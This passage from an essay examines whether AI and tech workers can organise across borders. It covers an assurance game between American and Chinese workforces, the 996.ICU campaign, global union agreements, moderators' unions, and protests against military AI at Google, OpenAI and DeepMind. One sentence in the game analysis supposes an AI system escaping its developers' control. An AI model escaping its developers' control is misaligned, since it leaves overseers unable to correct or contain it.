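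Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal, two German sociologists, replied in 1980 that Olson had treated unions like any other association. Employers need much less from their associations. A firm has already combined many people's capital under one management, its interests mostly come down to profit, and it can support a lobby group just by paying for it. Workers have a mixture of needs, such as pay, safety and free time, that nobody can add up in money. A union's power also depends on whether its members will actually stop work, and Olson's theory implies they never would. Offe and Wiesenthal concluded that a union must also change what its members want, so that letting colleagues down feels like a loss. The west coast dockers' union in America did this when it enlarged its members' community of fate. The task gets harder as unions grow, because they have more varied members and more officials,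 and it would be extremely hard for a union spread over thirty countries.

### A game between two workforces

Workers who are willing to act may still hold back if they doubt that workers abroad will do the same. Take two workforces, one American and one Chinese, each building an AI system that its members think dangerous. Each can refuse the work or continue. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the workers:

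| | Chinese workers refuse | Chinese workers continue |
|---|---|---|
| American workers refuse | 4 each | Americans 0, Chinese 3 |
| American workers continue | Americans 3, Chinese 0 | 2 each |

The workforces in both countries do best if nobody builds the system. A workforce that refuses alone loses pay or jobs, and the other side builds the system anyway.

Let p be the probability, in the Americans' view, that the Chinese will refuse. On average, refusing is worth 4p to the Americans, while continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so refusing is better if p is greater than two-thirds. The Chinese face the same calculation. Jaurès tried to solve this assurance problem in 1914 with a simultaneous strike.

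A two-thirds chance of refusal is harder to reach for a workforce than for one person, because many people have to refuse. If three Chinese laboratories could each build the system and decided independently, each would have to be about 87 per cent likely to refuse for there to be a two-thirds chance that all three did. Protecting people who refuse would lower the required probability. If a strike fund or the offer of another job raised a lone refuser's outcome from 0 to 1, the required probability would fall to one-half.

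If workers share in a national victory, a workforce that continues alone might get 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from refusing. Workers therefore do better by continuing, even if they are certain that the other side will refuse. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both workforces continue and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both refused.

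Much of the disagreement between internationalists and nationalists is about how much winning alone is worth to workers. If it is worth 3.5, they need to be at least 80 per cent sure of each other, and if it is worth 4 or more, no amount of trust is enough.

### The objection that only one side would stop

Nationalists can argue that refusing to build AI systems restrains only one side. Chinese engineers would take a far greater risk by refusing than engineers in open societies would. An appeal to all AI workers would therefore mostly restrain Americans and their allies. German socialists had a similar fear in 1910, that a general strike would mostly restrain Germany. Workers who refused would also impose the consequences on compatriots who never agreed to them.

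One answer is that workers may gain little from a national victory. In the earlier example of automation, workers in the rich country gained only if their government taxed the owners' new profits. This answer is reasonable when the concern is money, but it is weak on security because a military defeat would hurt workers whoever owned the AI companies.

A dangerous system could also harm the country that builds it. Suppose a country working alone takes more care than two countries in a race, so that a lone refuser gets 2.5 instead of 0 and a lone continuer still gets 3. Refusing is then better whatever the other side does. This could be true of a system that might escape its developers' control, but it is less likely for an ordinary weapon, which mostly harms the other side.

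Workers may also face the same choice repeatedly. Each workforce could then refuse for as long as the other did, and go back to work for good if the other stopped refusing. If the lone continuer gets 5, a workforce that stops refusing gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Refusing is the better policy if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. But each workforce has to be able to see what the other is doing, and the arrangement fails if one round could give the winner a permanent lead.

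A more practical reply is that workers can make their refusal conditional. American researchers could promise to stop on the condition that China accepts limits that inspectors can verify, and press their own government to negotiate those limits. They would then not need a promise from colleagues in China, but they would depend on both governments for that assurance.

The objection does not apply to most of what workers in the AI industry ask for. A moderator who wants counselling or a labeller who wants a living wage is not asking anyone to slow weapons development. The objection is strongest against a strike that would stop all of a country's most advanced AI work while its rival was close behind.

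### The 996.ICU campaign

Many Chinese technology workers took action in 2019, contrary to the objection's assumption that they will not. That March, a group of Chinese programmers anonymously published a protest called 996.ICU on GitHub, Microsoft's website for storing and sharing code. The name refers to working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, and to the programmers' warning that people who kept this up could end up in intensive care. Chinese labour law allows a normal week of 44 hours, plus 36 hours of overtime a month. Someone working 72 hours a week exceeds the overtime limit within two weeks.

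In *Why the 996.ICU Movement Must Not Be Forgotten in the United States*, Tan (2021) describes how programmers in the campaign compiled a blacklist of companies that demanded overtime, including Alibaba and Huawei, and a whitelist of companies with reasonable hours. They wrote a software licence that required any company using the code to obey labour law. They also used a page meant for reporting software faults to compare employers, which had been close to taboo.

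Within a few weeks, users had bookmarked the project more than 258,000 times, making it the second most bookmarked in GitHub's history. Many of the accounts were anonymous, so nobody knows how many belonged to Chinese programmers. Bookmarking also takes almost no effort, which partly explains why Olson's free-rider problem did not stop the campaign.

GitHub was a good choice because Chinese technology companies rely on it for their daily work, and blocking the whole site would have hurt them. Tencent and Alibaba blocked only the campaign's page in their own web browsers, so readers could switch to another browser. Global Voices' *How Chinese tech workers are organizing the online #996 labor movement* (2019) reports that the chief executives of Alibaba, JD.com and Sogou defended the schedule in public, which made the protest better known. Jack Ma of Alibaba called overtime a privilege, and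 Richard Liu of JD.com called the protesters slackers. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, criticised the long hours and suggested that labour inspectors intervene.

Tan, then a software engineer at Microsoft, organised a letter of support with colleagues. They feared that China would press Microsoft to take the project down, and asked the company to keep it "uncensored and available to everyone". They also said openly that they had a selfish reason to care, because multinational companies would "pit workers against each other in a race to the bottom". TechNode's *Microsoft workers petition to defend viral 996 GitHub repository* (2019) reported 30 employee signatures. Globe Monitor's *US Microsoft and GitHub Workers Support Chinese IT Workers’ 996.ICU movement* reproduces a later version with 336, some of them from China. People in Turkey, Singapore, Britain, France and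 Spain also signed, and Chinese programmers wrote to thank them.

GitHub kept the project online, but talk of the letter died down within weeks, and Tan does not know whether the contacts lasted. In an interview in Asian Labour Review, *Tech Workers and Rising Class Consciousness in China*, Tan concluded that the campaign had "basically failed". No major company gave up 996, and the online retailer Pinduoduo later required some staff to work 380 hours a month. In August 2021 China's highest court and labour ministry published rulings confirming that the schedule was already illegal. By 2025 some AI start-ups in San Francisco were also advertising for people willing to work 996.

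The campaign shows that Chinese technology workers can act together on a large scale when conditions are right. Participants could remain anonymous, asked companies to obey an existing law, and avoided criticising the government. An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous system is in a much worse position, because the manager knows who has refused and the state may want the project as much as the company does.

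Pay also divided the programmers. Tan reports that AI specialists could earn more than a million yuan ($155,000) a year, while some beginners earned 6,000 yuan ($930) a month for the same brutal hours. Many of the top earners accepted the schedule as necessary for their success. The AI specialists' refusal would also matter most in the game.

### Why Chinese workers cannot easily build an organisation

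China has one legal union federation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which follows the leadership of the Communist Party. Every workplace union must belong to it, and a new one needs approval from the union body above it. The federation has around 300 million members and sometimes helps them with legal claims, but managers often hold office in its workplace branches. If staff stop work, the Trade Union Law requires the union to pass on their demands and help restart production.

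China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, but striking is not in itself a crime, and workers still protest often. Kris Li, in a student commentary for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, cites China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that counted about 540 protests in the first four months of 2025. The authorities often tolerate a dispute over unpaid wages at a single employer but treat people who connect workers at different employers much more harshly. In 2018, police detained workers who had tried to set up a union at Jasic, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, and then students who had come from elsewhere to support them. Chen Guojiang, who organised couriers across delivery platforms, was jailed in 2019 over strike actions and again in 2021 after exposing practices at the platform Ele.me. Li adds that some local police have begun to use DeepSeek's models,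 which could make organisers easier to find.

A DeepSeek researcher who signed a public pledge with colleagues in London would therefore be doing what the authorities punish most, and the foreign contacts would probably make the punishment worse. So the nationalist is largely right about the facts. The workers who can organise freely include American and British engineers, Korean chip workers and Dutch workers who make chip equipment, and their work mostly supplies the American side of the AI race. If they built a strong alliance, its strikes would probably slow American AI more than Chinese AI.

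### Global unions and their agreements

Outside China, the largest international labour organisations are the global union federations, which national unions join by industry. UNI Global Union, the federation for services, has affiliates in 150 countries that represent 20 million workers, according to the US Department of Labor. A federation like UNI cannot order anyone to strike. Its main tool is the global framework agreement, in which a multinational promises to respect the same basic labour rights wherever it operates. Global Deal's *Operationalising human rights due diligence through global framework agreements* reports that more than 100 companies have signed one.

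Headquarters signs global framework agreements, but local managers have to carry them out. Fichter (2025), in *Transnational regulation of decent work through Global Framework Agreements*, calls this an "ongoing challenge" and argues that agreements need training, monitoring and detailed procedures for disputes. Tom Hayes, who writes for an employers' association, goes further, calling voluntary global agreements a failure that has pushed unions to seek enforceable laws. IndustriALL, the federation for manufacturing, mining and energy, cites successes, such as a 2024 dispute over remote work at the Italian energy company Enel. But Italian unions are strong anyway, so the Enel case is weak evidence that the agreements work.

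Teleperformance, which employs many content moderators and data workers in countries where unions are weak, signed a global agreement with UNI after years of pressure. France's duty of vigilance law requires large French companies to prevent serious abuses in their operations abroad. UNI and Sherpa, a French legal group, used it against Teleperformance in 2019, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Formal notice sent to Teleperformance re compliance with duty of vigilance law*. The following year, UNI and four French unions complained to the French office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, alleging violations in ten countries. In late 2022 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism exposed the conditions of moderators in Colombia, the Colombian government opened an investigation, and Teleperformance's shares fell by about a third. The company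 signed the agreement with UNI on 1 December that year.

The three-year agreement with Teleperformance covered nearly 500,000 employees in 95 countries, but local unions then had to negotiate their own agreements to gain access to workplaces. After a year, UNI Global Union (2023) reported five such agreements, in Colombia, El Salvador, Jamaica, Poland and Romania. They covered just over 50,000 people, about a tenth of the workforce, most of them in Colombia. According to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs historic agreement allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023), witnesses in Colombia had earlier seen security staff harass union organisers near the company's offices.

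The agreement has helped some workers who had little other protection. Irish law does not oblige employers to recognise unions, but Teleperformance's Irish staff, who all work from home, won recognition through the agreement, according to UNI Global Union's *Global agreement in action* (2025). In El Salvador, organisers used it to recruit most of the founders of a new call-centre union.

Organising has gone less well in Kenya. In April 2025 Teleperformance agreed to recognise the Communication Workers' Union of Kenya, let its representatives in and stay neutral while they recruited, according to UNI Global Union's *Implementation agreement with Teleperformance in Kenya sets path for organizing* (2025). Seventeen months later the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups served their notice on the parent company. In CGT-FAPT's *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (2026),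 they allege that several employees in Nairobi lost their contracts after protesting over the 2025 death of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian colleague who moderated TikTok, and describe a general fear of speaking up. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who heads one of the Kenyan groups, told Radio France Internationale that Teleperformance recruits foreigners for their languages and often leaves them without legal status, so they are afraid to complain. The company did not respond to the broadcaster, whose report allAfrica republished.

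These allegations come from people preparing a lawsuit, and some of the dismissals may predate the neutrality agreement. But CGT-FAPT also joined UNI's complaint in 2020, so one of the unions behind the original campaign evidently thinks the agreement is not enough. In the notice, the prospective plaintiffs ask for decent pay, less exposure to violent material and psychological care that continues after a contract ends. They gave Teleperformance until 9 December 2026 to improve its plan or face a possible case in a Paris court.

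Seafarers have gone further than any other group of workers in organising across borders. Shipowners can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia and hire a crew from almost anywhere, and this practice pulled wages towards those of the lowest-paid crews. The International Transport Workers' Federation began campaigning against it in 1948. Since 2003 the federation has negotiated pay with international employers for crews of all nationalities on thousands of ships. Unions in rich countries wanted a high minimum wage, while Philippine and Indian unions wanted one low enough to keep their members in work, and they compromised. Dockers help enforce the agreements by threatening not to handle ships without one.

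This is the best evidence that unions can organise across large differences in pay. Data workers lack a group like the dockers with the power to enforce a minimum for them. Engineers at AI companies could try to fill that role by refusing to use data from contractors that mistreat their staff.

### Moderators and data workers

Moderators in Nairobi first tried to organise in 2019 at Sama, then a Facebook contractor. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reports that they threatened to strike over pay and conditions, and that Daniel Motaung, who led the effort, lost his job. In May 2023 more than 150 outsourced technology workers voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. By October it had about 400 members, mostly Kenyan, according to Sowetan's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights* (2023).

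In April 2025 unions from nine countries met in Nairobi and founded the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators* lists the countries as Ghana, Kenya, Turkey, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines. The alliance wants to bargain with the technology companies and their contractors. Its first act, that June, was to ask TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt eight protections throughout their supply chains. UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) lists the protections, which include limits on exposure to disturbing material, no quotas for the worst of it, 24-hour counselling, permanent contracts and the right to bargain. The demands are based on surveys and interviews in six countries, where more than 80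 per cent of the moderators surveyed wanted their employer to do more for their mental health. The alliance does not yet seem to have won an agreement with any of the four companies.

Data workers have also begun to meet across borders. Workers from Kenya and Germany compared conditions in Nairobi and drafted joint demands, according to SUPERRR's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. Their shared complaints included low wages, outsourcing and poor health protection. The hypothetical workers in Berlin and Nairobi in the earlier example agreed on this kind of issue when they compared a modest pay floor with no rule. A dispute over which country should get the work would test the alliance more.

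*Asia's Gig Workers Unite Across Borders to Fight for Rights* (Le and Hendrix, 2026) describes a meeting in Bangkok of delivery riders, remote outsourcing workers, artists and trade unionists from India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Philippine call-centre and data workers have mostly directed their anger at their own government. *AI Labor in Asia* (Teerakowitkajorn, 2025) reports that they demanded the resignation of the official in charge of the national wage commission after she dismissed them as "just minimum wage earners".

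The newest organisation, Data Workers United, held its first event online in late November 2026 with more than a hundred people. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States founded it with two campaigning and research groups. The founders plan to offer training and support for labour disputes over the next two years, and perhaps hold a world congress in autumn 2027. They draw inspiration from works councils at TikTok and two contractors in Germany, the first moderators' strikes in Spain and the Data Labelers Association in Kenya. German law gives employees the right to elect a works council, so the works councils there depended more on national institutions than on help from abroad.

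Much of this activity relies on outside funding. A philanthropic organisation in the network of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, funds Data Workers United. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, supported the 2025 meeting in Nairobi and the one in Bangkok. Outside money avoids Olson's problem, since poor workers don't have to pay for a campaign that might help everyone, but it can disappear for reasons unrelated to them. According to UNI Global Union, the new union in El Salvador lost the support of an American labour organisation when the Trump administration cut foreign aid.

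Teerakowitkajorn, who has worked with Asian labour groups for more than a decade, has a different worry about outside help. In his experience, campaign groups that name and shame companies often end up with voluntary codes and audits, which companies use to delay. He finds that lawyers and consultants benefit, while workers have less chance to deal with the company themselves. The French notice partly avoids this danger because a court could enforce the law behind it and because a group of data labellers is among those bringing it.

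### Networks of technology workers

Engineers and other technology staff have mostly used looser networks. The Tech Workers Coalition began in California and now has local groups in several countries, including one in Bangalore since 2019. It publishes a newsletter, runs training and helps people who want to unionise, but as it explains in *Worker power in the tech industry*, it is not a union itself. It therefore cannot bargain with an employer. Its latest projects include Down with Data Centers, an international weekend of protest that it describes as an action against large technology companies.

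Niebler, cited by Sum and colleagues, found that cross-border organising in the industry works mainly through informal online networks outside traditional unions. The 2018 walkouts at Google and the American support for 996.ICU are examples. Such networks let workers organise quickly and with little money. In May 2019, drivers in several countries turned off the Uber app for some hours shortly before the company went public. But a network without dues, staff or agreed procedures has trouble keeping people together after the event, as the Microsoft employees who wrote the letter found.

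In 2021, Google workers' American union formed Alpha Global, an alliance with Google workers in other countries that was meant to be more permanent. Tan welcomed it in an essay for Progressive International but admitted that such actions had been "few and far between".

### What else stands in the way

Many countries forbid the kind of help that made the seafarers' campaign effective. In a secondary strike, workers stop work to support people in a dispute with a different employer. The United States banned unions from calling most such strikes in 1947, and Britain had outlawed them by 1990. If data labellers at a contractor in Nairobi went on strike, a union at Google's London office could not lawfully call a strike to support them.

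Nordic law gives workers relatively broad freedom to support strikes in other countries. In October 2023 the Swedish union IF Metall went on strike against Tesla because the company would not sign a collective agreement. Dockers in Denmark, Norway and Finland then refused to handle Tesla cars bound for Sweden. Tesla had still not signed two years later, partly because it found other ways to bring cars in.

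Subcontracting lets a technology company control work without being the workers' legal employer. Telus, a Canadian contractor for TikTok, fired union activists in Turkey in 2025. A moderator there who called herself Özlem says in UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025) that Telus managers answer complaints by saying TikTok requires these conditions. This excuse may be partly true, since Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) reports that outsourcing firms must meet tight deadlines and high targets or risk losing their clients.

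Even a successful union can shrink before it gets a contract. Writers and designers who worked on Google's help pages through the contractor Accenture began their union campaign in June 2023, and most of them lost their jobs that year. The remaining 25 or so ratified an agreement in December 2024. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) reports that the agreement guarantees remote work and gives workers a say in the software they use.

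An employer can also move the work abroad. After about 80 Google contractors in Pittsburgh unionised, their employer, HCL, began to shift work to Poland, according to Tan. The threat is greater for data workers, because a labelling project needs little more than laptops and an internet connection. If a union wins a pay rise in one country, the jobs can move to another unless workers there are ready to ask for the same.

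Secrecy makes it hard for those workers to find each other. Many data workers sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their jobs, and contractors in Asia blacklist people who complain, as Teerakowitkajorn describes. At the launch of Data Workers United, someone asked how to organise where no community of data workers existed yet. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised his colleagues to start by talking to others and collecting information, which could already breach some of their contracts.

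The same action can carry very unequal risks for workers in different countries. A Microsoft engineer who signed the 996 letter may have worried about promotion, but a moderator in Nairobi without a valid work permit could face deportation, and an organiser in Shenzhen could go to prison. Better-paid workers could reduce this inequality by paying for lawyers, strike funds or a few months' rent, much as the dockers' union helped Harry Bridges. This support would help protect anyone who ended up refusing alone, so workers would need less certainty that others would join them.

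## Workers who refuse military AI

The AI workers who have refused most openly are those who object to military contracts. Since 2018, employees of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed petitions, occupied offices and resigned to keep armed forces from using what they build. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are now trying to form a union, largely for the same purpose. Rolls-Royce workers in Scotland made a similar refusal when they left the Chilean air force's engines in a yard for four years, but AI researchers are at a large disadvantage because they cannot take back a model the company already runs. Their refusal to work mostly affects later models.

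Workers who refuse to work on military AI oppose their employer and often a government, but they are not necessarily internationalists. Some might refuse out of solidarity with the people abroad whom the work would harm. Others might refuse because they believe it violates their professional ethics to use their skills this way. An American might also refuse out of loyalty to the Constitution, if he thinks the government wants to use AI against its own citizens.

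What would satisfy workers who refuse military AI depends on their objection. If a rival company takes over the contract, an engineer who only wanted to avoid taking part has succeeded, even though people abroad are no safer. If the government promises not to use the technology against its own citizens, it has answered the constitutional objection, but not an objection made on behalf of foreigners.

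### Project Maven

Google's employees won their biggest concession at their first attempt, when they protested against Project Maven. The Pentagon launched the project in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and Google was one of its contractors. Many employees learned of this from the press in March 2018. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes their open letter, in which they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees, almost 5 per cent of the workforce, eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned.

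In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract. It also published AI Principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google was giving up fairly little immediate revenue. It had told its staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, though some managers hoped it would lead to much more. Google also had reason to keep its engineers, who were hard to replace at the time. The signatories had appealed partly to the firm's own interest, warning that Maven would damage its brand and its ability to compete for talent.

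The Pentagon lost very little when Google gave up its drone work on Project Maven, because Amazon and Microsoft took it over, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Maven has reportedly helped with targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google's ban on AI for weapons lasted less than seven years, until February 2025.

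The Maven protest was mainly a victory for professional ethics. The signatories asked Google to stay out of one kind of work, and for some years it did. Many of them surely cared about people under American drones, but those people gained little when the military changed suppliers.

### Project Nimbus and No Tech for Apartheid

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, called Project Nimbus, to build data centres there and supply public bodies with cloud computing. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Employees who wanted to repeat the success of 2018 therefore had to ask their employer to do something the contract prohibited.

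That October, about 400 Google and Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter against the contract. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign of workers from both companies and outside activists, has opposed it since. In April 2024, its members occupied Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and, by the campaign's count, dismissed about 50 employees.

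Google has maintained that the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But Breese cites training materials leaked in 2022 that showed Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. In 2025 journalists obtained documents about a secret code that Google and Amazon had agreed to use to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data. Many of the campaigners, and some scholars and human rights groups, call Israel's conduct in Gaza genocide, which Israel denies.

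Microsoft's employees began a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. One of its founders, Hossam Nasr, told In These Times that Microsoft dismissed him by telephone in October 2024, the day after he held a vigil on its campus for people killed in Gaza. But in September 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its services, after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

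It is hard to tell how much the protests contributed to Microsoft's decision, since the newspaper's evidence might have been enough on its own. The contracts may have mattered more, because Microsoft could enforce a rule it already had, whereas Google had signed away much of its freedom to do the same.

These two campaigns are the clearest examples in the industry of workers accepting a real loss for people abroad. The campaigners would not be satisfied if another company took over the contracts. But people in Gaza can do little for a dismissed programmer in Seattle, so the campaigners' conduct is closer to altruism than to mutual solidarity.

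### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The dispute of February 2026 began between Anthropic and the US government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" term to AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th.

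Google and OpenAI were also negotiating with the Pentagon. Some of their employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter organised by people outside the industry. The signers asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". By the afternoon of the 26th, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signers the next day, about half of them anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number at almost a thousand.

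The signatories saw their situation as an assurance problem, much like the one Jaurès tried to solve in 1914. They wrote that the government was using each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signatures showed employees at each firm how many people at the other agreed with them. But executives negotiate the contracts, so a letter from engineers gave Google's executives no assurance about what OpenAI's would do.

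On 27 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That day, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement. OpenAI said its red lines included bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified contract. It planned to run the models only in its own cloud, where it could check how the military used them. The contract nevertheless allowed the military to use them for "all lawful purposes".

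Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) points out that the public has no proof of it. After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance*. The signatories may deserve some credit for the change, although many other people complained too. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. She thought surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

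The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. They appealed, quite possibly sincerely, to the national interest, arguing that punishing a leading American company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

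In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate challenge under a 2018 procurement law, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude.

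In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", which Breese says includes mission planning and weapons targeting. More than 600 employees had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against it. Within about two months of the February letter, both companies had therefore accepted terms close to those Anthropic had refused.

Support was much lower than in 2018. About a thousand people signed in February, or roughly half of one per cent of the 200,000 or so employees at the two companies. Most people at Google do not work on AI, so the share among those who do was probably much higher. But technology workers have also had less bargaining power since 2022, and the Pentagon now offers work worth more than a $9 million experiment.

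The February letter is evidence against the firm-centred view. Hundreds of people asked their own employers to pass up a valuable contract and side with a competitor. This could have cost OpenAI's staff money, since they own shares in the company. The letter is weaker evidence of solidarity among workers, because the signatories wanted to protect another company and its management.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

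Google DeepMind's employees in London began to organise in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons. In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them. According to Computer Weekly, staff wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the American military, restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

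The CWU's members at DeepMind had backed the request by 98 per cent, but the company told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. The 98 per cent figure covers only people who had already joined the union, so it is weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to WIRED, an employee at the first meeting read out a letter from colleagues who felt that the company had treated them as "a problem handed off to HR", and human resources staff interrupted twice. The employees also accused Google of closing internal chat groups and stopping people from replying to company messages about the union. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

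The two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes. The committee must decide whether they have enough support to trigger a ballot. By 1 December it had not announced a date, though organisers expected a vote soon. WIRED reported that about 1,000 staff would qualify, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. She also writes that the unions would need only a simple majority of the votes cast. If half of 1,200 people took part, 301 votes would be enough, about a quarter of the staff. The organisers hope for a higher turnout.

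They could still lose. In November, staff at the video-game company Rockstar voted against a recognition deal (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). The committee may also have to decide which workers the union would represent. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes such a disagreement over the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

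Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned on 20 October, did more than anyone else to publicise the campaign. She is Italian, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on saving energy in electricity grids. She learned about Nimbus and followed the war in Gaza while on maternity leave. When she returned to work in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how they could do "AI for good" without talking about the contract. A manager refused to discuss the contract at a meeting, and the company deleted articles she had posted that contained the word "genocide".

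*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the engineer, Liguori, combined sick leave with holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon. Her resignation did not change the contract, but it did change Google's position on the clauses DeepMind's researchers had signed, which banned them for life from disparaging the company. Liguori broke hers in public, and in early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving.

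Resignations hurt the campaign because each one removes a supporter from the ballot. Liguori, for example, had been part of the union effort. But DeepMind is afraid of losing people. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) describes low morale and an exodus of talent. Researchers who are hard to replace get most of their leverage from threatening to leave.

Some DeepMind staff around the world have considered "research strikes", in which they would keep the products running but stop making significant improvements. Liguori believes that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models. She may be right about a long strike, but customers, including military ones, would find a short research strike hard to notice.

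The campaign's supporters have different motives. John Chadfield of the CWU spoke of technology workers "connecting with some of the most oppressed people" on the basis of solidarity. One employee wanted an end to harm to "Iranians and human lives anywhere". Others seem to object more as professionals whose employer has broken its word. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote To Unionize Over Military AI Deals* quotes an employee who said that many colleagues had believed in the company's promise to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Restoring the pledge would satisfy that complaint, but those objecting on behalf of Palestinians would also want Nimbus to end.

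### Whether a union can bargain over ethics

British law partly supports DeepMind's managers in refusing to bargain over contracts and technologies. The statutory procedure can force an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and other matters require the employer's agreement. Google named the same three subjects in May, when it told reporters that it had declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

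A union that can bargain over pay could accept a smaller rise for DeepMind's staff in return for a clause that lets them refuse military projects, and no law prevents Google from agreeing. A recognised union would also find it easier to raise the subject every year.

A strike over ethics would be legally riskier. British unions are protected from being sued over a strike only if it is part of a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract excusing its members from such broadcasts. In 1982, in a case about the International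 Transport Workers' Federation, a House of Lords judge doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily.

An individual right of refusal is easier to bargain over than an end to Google's military contracts, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work. But it would achieve much less, because if a tenth of the staff opted out of a project, managers could assign the rest to it.

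Other unions at Google are focusing more on everyday working conditions. In November the company agreed to let Prospect, a union for professionals, recruit in its British offices, days after a new law gave unions a right of access. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Like the American west coast dockers' union, Prospect is starting with ordinary benefits, which may attract employees who have no view on Nimbus.

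### Whom the demands would protect

Individual demands are easier to classify than whole campaigns, because most campaigns contain more than one kind:

| Demand | Who would be safer | Would a change of supplier satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google builds no warfare technology (2018) | Few people, if others build it | Yes |
| End Project Nimbus | Palestinians, if nobody replaces the service | No |
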